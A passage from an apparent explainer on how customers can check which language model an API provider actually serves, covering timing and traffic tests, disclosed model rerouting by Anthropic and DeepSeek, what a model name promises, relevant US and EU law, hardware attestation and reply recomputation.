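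Both studies used a fairly crude measurement, the time taken by the whole reply, which increases when the model writes more. Neither recorded the gaps between tokens or the packet sizes that traffic classifiers use, so a traffic classifier might have done better.

### What traffic adds when the auditor can read the reply

The traffic classifier in the 2026 benchmark by Pouryousef and colleagues relied mainly on the sizes of the encrypted pieces, which add little for an auditor who can read the reply. The auditor can still use timing, but timing alone was much less accurate in the benchmark, and a gateway's software can alter it.

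Timing may not avoid the mistakes of the text tests. Added instructions also made the benchmark's classifier much less accurate, so a text test and a traffic test might both wrongly flag the same honest service as substituting its model.

Timing can still help to explain a strange result. A dishonest service could save money by storing old answers and resending them, which would make its replies less varied. Bruckner checked 2,040 cases where a model gave the same answer every time. Only 14 had unusually fast replies, and none was close to the near-instant reply that a stored answer would allow. This helped to rule out stored answers as the reason for the repetition.

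Miao and colleagues warn that a gateway could recognise test questions and send only those to the real model. But customers can also time their ordinary requests, which text audits don't examine, at no extra cost. A sudden change in response times could be a reason to investigate.

As of December 2026, no known published audit has proved model substitution by timing alone. In 2025, Alhazbi and colleagues proposed using timing to catch a dishonest reseller but didn't try it. Text tests are much more developed, since researchers have run them on commercial services and on models released in 2026, often for less than a dollar per audit. But these tests can't prove substitution either. Miao and colleagues acknowledge that their test can't distinguish a swapped model from other changes to the service, and Wang and colleagues say much the same of theirs. To settle the question, a customer would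 need evidence from inside the service, such as a disclosure from the provider or attestation by its hardware.

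## Disclosed rerouting and proof of the model served

Providers sometimes openly substitute a different model for the one a customer requested. In June 2026, Anthropic began passing some sensitive requests for Claude Fable 5 to an older model and labelling the replies. In September, DeepSeek announced that a cheaper model would answer all requests for its V4 Pro, but cancelled the plan before it took effect. An identity test would show a mismatch in a case like Anthropic's, even though the provider had broken no promise. An audit therefore has to start from what the provider promised, which is often vaguer than customers assume.

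### Fable 5 and its stand-in

When Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June, it announced that Claude Opus 4.8, its next most capable model, would answer queries on some topics. The company feared that attackers could misuse Fable's skills in areas such as cybersecurity and biology. Automated checks examine every request, and flagged ones can go to Opus. Anthropic said this affected under 5% of sessions on average, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5 with advanced safety safeguards*.

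In Anthropic's own apps, the switch happens by default. The user sees a notice, and the reply is labeled with the model that wrote it, as Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains. The conversation then stays on Opus until the user changes it back. If the user has turned switching off, the conversation pauses instead.

The API has the opposite default. A flagged request returns a refusal unless the developer asked for a fallback in that request. Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026), in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, explain that with a fallback, the response names the model that answered, and a usage record lists every model tried. Developers need the record because a streamed reply doesn't always mark the switch. If the checks stop Fable before it has written anything, the stream begins with Opus's text. If they stop it partway,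 Opus continues from the unfinished text, producing a reply written by two models, which a traffic classifier that must name a single model can't label correctly.

Fortune (2026) reported launch prices for Fable of $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, twice those of Opus 4.8. When Opus replies instead, customers pay Opus's rate. A request with 10,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output costs 15 cents on Fable and 7.5 cents on Opus. At first, Anthropic didn't charge for input that Fable's checks blocked before any output. By September it was charging for such blocks in some categories, including biology, to discourage coordinated attacks on its safeguards. A biologist whose harmless question is blocked can therefore pay for both the unanswered Fable prompt and Opus's reply.

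Anthropic was at first less open about one category of requests. Fable's 319-page system card, a technical document published with the model, described measures to limit the model's effectiveness at tasks such as building training systems for advanced language models. Willison (2026), a software developer and blogger, drew attention to the passage under the heading "If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know". Customers could find out that the limits existed but not whether they had affected a particular reply. Willison reported the next day that, after protests from AI researchers, Anthropic had told Fortune that these requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8 and had apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff".

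Anthropic has since extended labelled switching to other models. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, Opus 5.5 now passes some biology requests to Opus 5.

### DeepSeek's cancelled plan

On 10 September, DeepSeek (2026) released V4.1 Flash and announced that it would use the new model to answer all requests for the older V4 Pro, at the Flash price, from 04:00 UTC on 14 September until V4.1 Pro was ready. TechNode (2026) reported that DeepSeek also notified API users.

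The reroute never happened. On 11 September, DeepSeek said it would keep V4 Pro available after the deadline at the same price because users had asked for it, according to IT Home's *DeepSeek将继续提供V4 Pro API调用服务* (2026). Yet in mid-November, the announcement in DeepSeek's English documentation still described the reroute as going ahead. Yotta Labs, which sells access to rival hosting, quotes a separate notice in the same documentation that V4 Pro would continue, in *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash Pricing* (2026). An auditor who found only the reroute announcement could mistake a breach for a permitted change.

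DeepSeek reroutes requests for the retired V4 Flash to V4.1 Flash, which has a new design and 552 billion parameters instead of 284 billion. DeepSeek's announcement doesn't specify which model name the responses carry. Yotta Labs advises customers to request V4.1 Flash by name so that their logs match the model served.

Several companies may offer the same open model at different precisions. OpenRouter, the gateway that forwards requests to many hosts, lists the precision of each host's copy or marks it as unknown. Customers can restrict their requests to chosen precisions. If they don't, OpenRouter generally favours cheaper hosts, and a quantized copy is cheaper to run.

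| Case | Where the customer can see it | Price of the reply | Does the response name what ran? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 falls back to Opus | Notice in the app, or the API's usage record | Opus rate | Yes |
| V4 Pro to V4.1 Flash (cancelled) | Announcement and notification | Would have been the Flash rate | Not stated |
| Old V4 Flash names to V4.1 Flash | Announcement | New Flash rate | Not stated |
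| Quantized copy through OpenRouter | List of hosts | That host's rate | The model, but not its precision |

Only Anthropic's arrangement lets a customer check which model produced each reply without consulting another page. Even then, the provider supplies the model name in the response, so a dishonest provider could give a false one.

### What a model's name promises

The weakest promise is that the customer will get whatever model currently has the name. DeepSeek's *Change Log* shows that the name "deepseek-chat" referred to six successive versions between March 2025 and April 2026, one of which lasted a week. Customers who used that name got improvements without changing their software, but couldn't expect the same model to answer the same question a few months later.

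A promise to serve fixed weights, meaning one exact set of parameters, is stronger than a promise about the model's name. DeepSeek retrained V4 Flash in July 2026 and kept the name, so the weights changed without breaking any promise about the name. A dated version is more precise. For example, DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* listed DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813 as the version behind "deepseek-v4-pro". Customers can see from the list which version they are getting, but the list doesn't oblige DeepSeek to keep supplying it.

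A host can run the same weights at different levels of precision. The fair standard is the precision at which the developer released the model. Developers have released many models with 16-bit numbers, so an 8-bit copy of one of those has lost some detail. But DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash mostly in 8-bit form, so a host running it at 8 bits delivers the original, while one running it at 4 bits doesn't.

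A provider might instead promise a level of quality and choose the model itself. DeepSeek justified its plan for V4 Pro in roughly this way, citing tests in which V4.1 Flash did better on performance, cost and speed. On DeepSeek's own figures, which Yotta Labs reproduces, V4.1 Flash scored 74.2 against V4 Pro's 62.7 on DeepSWE, a programming test. But without tools, it scored 36.8 against V4 Pro's 42.7 on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. The switch would therefore have helped programmers but might have given scholars worse answers. A promise of quality means little unless the provider specifies the test and the minimum score.

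The customer's needs determine which promise to check. A researcher who wants an experiment to be repeatable needs fixed weights at a known precision, while a shop with a chatbot may care only that the answers stay good. The audit should also allow for disclosed exceptions, because Fable's fallback could make an honest service fail the audit if a researcher's test questions include virology.

### Why a changed signature isn't a breach

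Traffic reflects the whole serving system, as the 2026 benchmark suggested, and customers seldom have a contract that fixes the hardware, software or route. Suppose a host makes 12 permitted changes to its system in a year and secretly swaps the model once, and all 13 events change the traffic signature. A customer who took each new signature as proof of a swap would be wrong 12 times out of 13.

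Timing can also miss a real change of model. DeepSeek's July retraining kept the design and size of V4 Flash, so the new version should have run at about the same speed on the same machines. A customer who had paid for fixed weights could have been switched to the new ones without any clear change in timing.

In either case, the customer needs evidence of a different kind, such as the text of the replies or the provider's own records.

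### What the law requires

Existing rules against deception probably cover an undisclosed model swap. In the United States, Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive business practices. Under the commission's 1983 policy statement, a claim or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead customers who are acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices. The commission doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone.

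A host would very likely fail this test if it advertised a model with 70 billion parameters and served one with 8 billion. It would have a better defence if it served an 8-bit copy of a 16-bit model without disclosing it, because it could argue that few customers would notice or care.

The commission has already applied these rules to claims about what an AI product can do. In 2025, it acted against Workado, which advertised a tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. The commission alleged that the tool was right only 53% of the time on general text. The case did not address which model was running.

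European Union law gives consumers more specific rights. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans misleading claims about a product's main characteristics. The Digital Content Directive of 2019 requires a digital service to match its description in the contract. A provider may change an ongoing service beyond what is needed to keep it in line with the contract only if the contract allows the change and gives a valid reason. The provider must tell the consumer clearly and charge nothing extra. If the change makes the service noticeably worse, the consumer can usually cancel without penalty within 30 days, unless the provider lets them keep the old version at no extra cost.

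Under the same directive, if a fault appears during an ongoing service, the provider generally has to prove that the service matched the contract. A consumer with a suspicious test result might therefore not need to prove which model answered.

But most API customers are businesses, and the Digital Content Directive doesn't protect them unless a member state extends it to them, so they have to rely mainly on their contracts. If a contract promises a dated version, delivering a different one is a breach. If it gives only a general model name and lets the provider update its services, the customer may have no claim even if the replies get worse. Business customers who care about the exact model should ask for a contract that specifies its version and numerical precision.

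No court or regulator is known to have decided whether a provider that sells a model under a given name is committed to particular weights or a particular precision. It is also unclear whether a statistical test of replies would be enough to prove a swap in court, especially since hidden instructions can make a service fail such a test even when it runs the advertised model. A customer of an anonymous shadow API may not know whom to sue.

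### Attestation by secure hardware

Stronger proof could come from the machine that runs the model. Some processors and graphics chips can run software in a protected area that the machine's owner can't normally read or alter. The manufacturer gives each chip a secret signing key. When the software starts, the hardware calculates a hash of it, a short code that changes if any of the software changes. To check the machine, the customer sends a random number, and the chip returns a signed statement containing that number and the hash. The random number stops a provider from replaying an old statement.

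A signed statement about the software can prove which model is served only if the software also hashes the weights as it loads them and includes the hash in the statement. The customer's encrypted connection must also end inside the protected area, or the provider could show a valid statement from one machine and answer from another.

For an open model, customers can calculate the expected hash from the published weights. Claude's weights are secret, but if Anthropic published a hash for each version, customers could confirm that the weights hadn't changed since last month without learning anything about them. They would need an independent auditor to confirm that these were the weights Anthropic had tested and described.

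Zhu, Yin and colleagues (2024) found in *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* that the protection slowed most typical language-model requests by less than 7%, and large models hardly at all. Providers would also have to build software that outsiders can inspect and publish a new hash with every update, which may be more of a burden for a company that updates its systems every week.

Customers would have to trust the chip makers, whoever inspected the software, and the data centre's physical security. In *TEE.fail* (2025), researchers attached a device costing less than $1,000 to a server's memory and extracted the secret keys that Intel processors use for attestation. An attacker with such keys can sign false statements. The attack requires physical access to the server, which the host has, so attestation is most convincing when the company that runs the model doesn't also run the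 data centre.

Apple uses attestation in Private Cloud Compute, which handles AI requests too demanding for a phone. The phone sends data only to servers that can prove they are running software Apple has made public. Google announced a similar system, Private AI Compute, in 2025. Both companies built these systems mainly for privacy, not to let customers check which model they had bought. A few smaller hosts, such as Tinfoil, sell attested access to open models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are not known to offer attestation of the model's weights to ordinary API customers.

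### Recomputing the reply

The other approach is to check the reply itself against a trusted copy of the model, as Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) do in *DiFR* ("divergence from reference").

A model normally chooses each token partly at random, so two honest runs can produce different replies. But computers generate their random numbers from a starting number called a seed. If the provider and the auditor use the same seed and the same sampling procedure, they should choose the same token almost every time. For each possible token, the auditor calculates

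total = model's score ÷ temperature + random number from the seed

The model should choose the token with the highest total. The auditor then measures how far the provider's choice fell short:

mismatch = highest total − total of the token the provider sent

Suppose the reply so far is "The library opens at" and the auditor's totals are 2.3 for "nine", 2.2 for "ten" and 0.4 for "noon". If the provider sent "nine", the mismatch is zero. If it sent "ten", the mismatch is 0.1, which rounding differences between two machines could explain. If it sent "noon", the mismatch is 1.9, which rounding could hardly explain. A single odd token is weak evidence, so the auditor averages the mismatch over many tokens.

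The researchers found that about 300 tokens of output were enough to tell a 4-bit copy from the proper model almost perfectly, scoring above 0.999 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. This is far stronger evidence of precision than any published traffic study offers, and a customer could use the method to check the precision that a host on OpenRouter advertises. A second version needs only two tokens, but the provider must also send a compressed record of the model's internal calculations.

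The basic version requires almost nothing of the provider beyond sharing the seed. The auditor needs hardware that can run the model, but checking a reply takes less time than generating one because the model can process all of the reply's tokens at once. A small random sample of replies may be enough, as long as the provider can't predict which ones the auditor will check.

A match shows that the reply is what the reference model would have written from the same input, so the auditor needs the exact input, including any instructions that the provider added. Having the exact input removes the main cause of false alarms in ordinary text tests, but the auditor can get it only if the provider cooperates. The method doesn't depend on chip makers' secret keys, but customers must either run the reference copy themselves or trust whoever does.

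When a model's weights are secret, only someone who has them can run the check. OpenAI or Anthropic could use it to audit the cloud companies that resell their models, but customers would need an independent auditor with a copy of the weights to audit OpenAI or Anthropic. No large provider is known to offer such audits to its customers. With open models, customers can already run a simpler check without a shared seed by setting the temperature to zero, so the model always picks the token with the highest score. But a dishonest host could notice the unusual setting and send only those requests to the real model.
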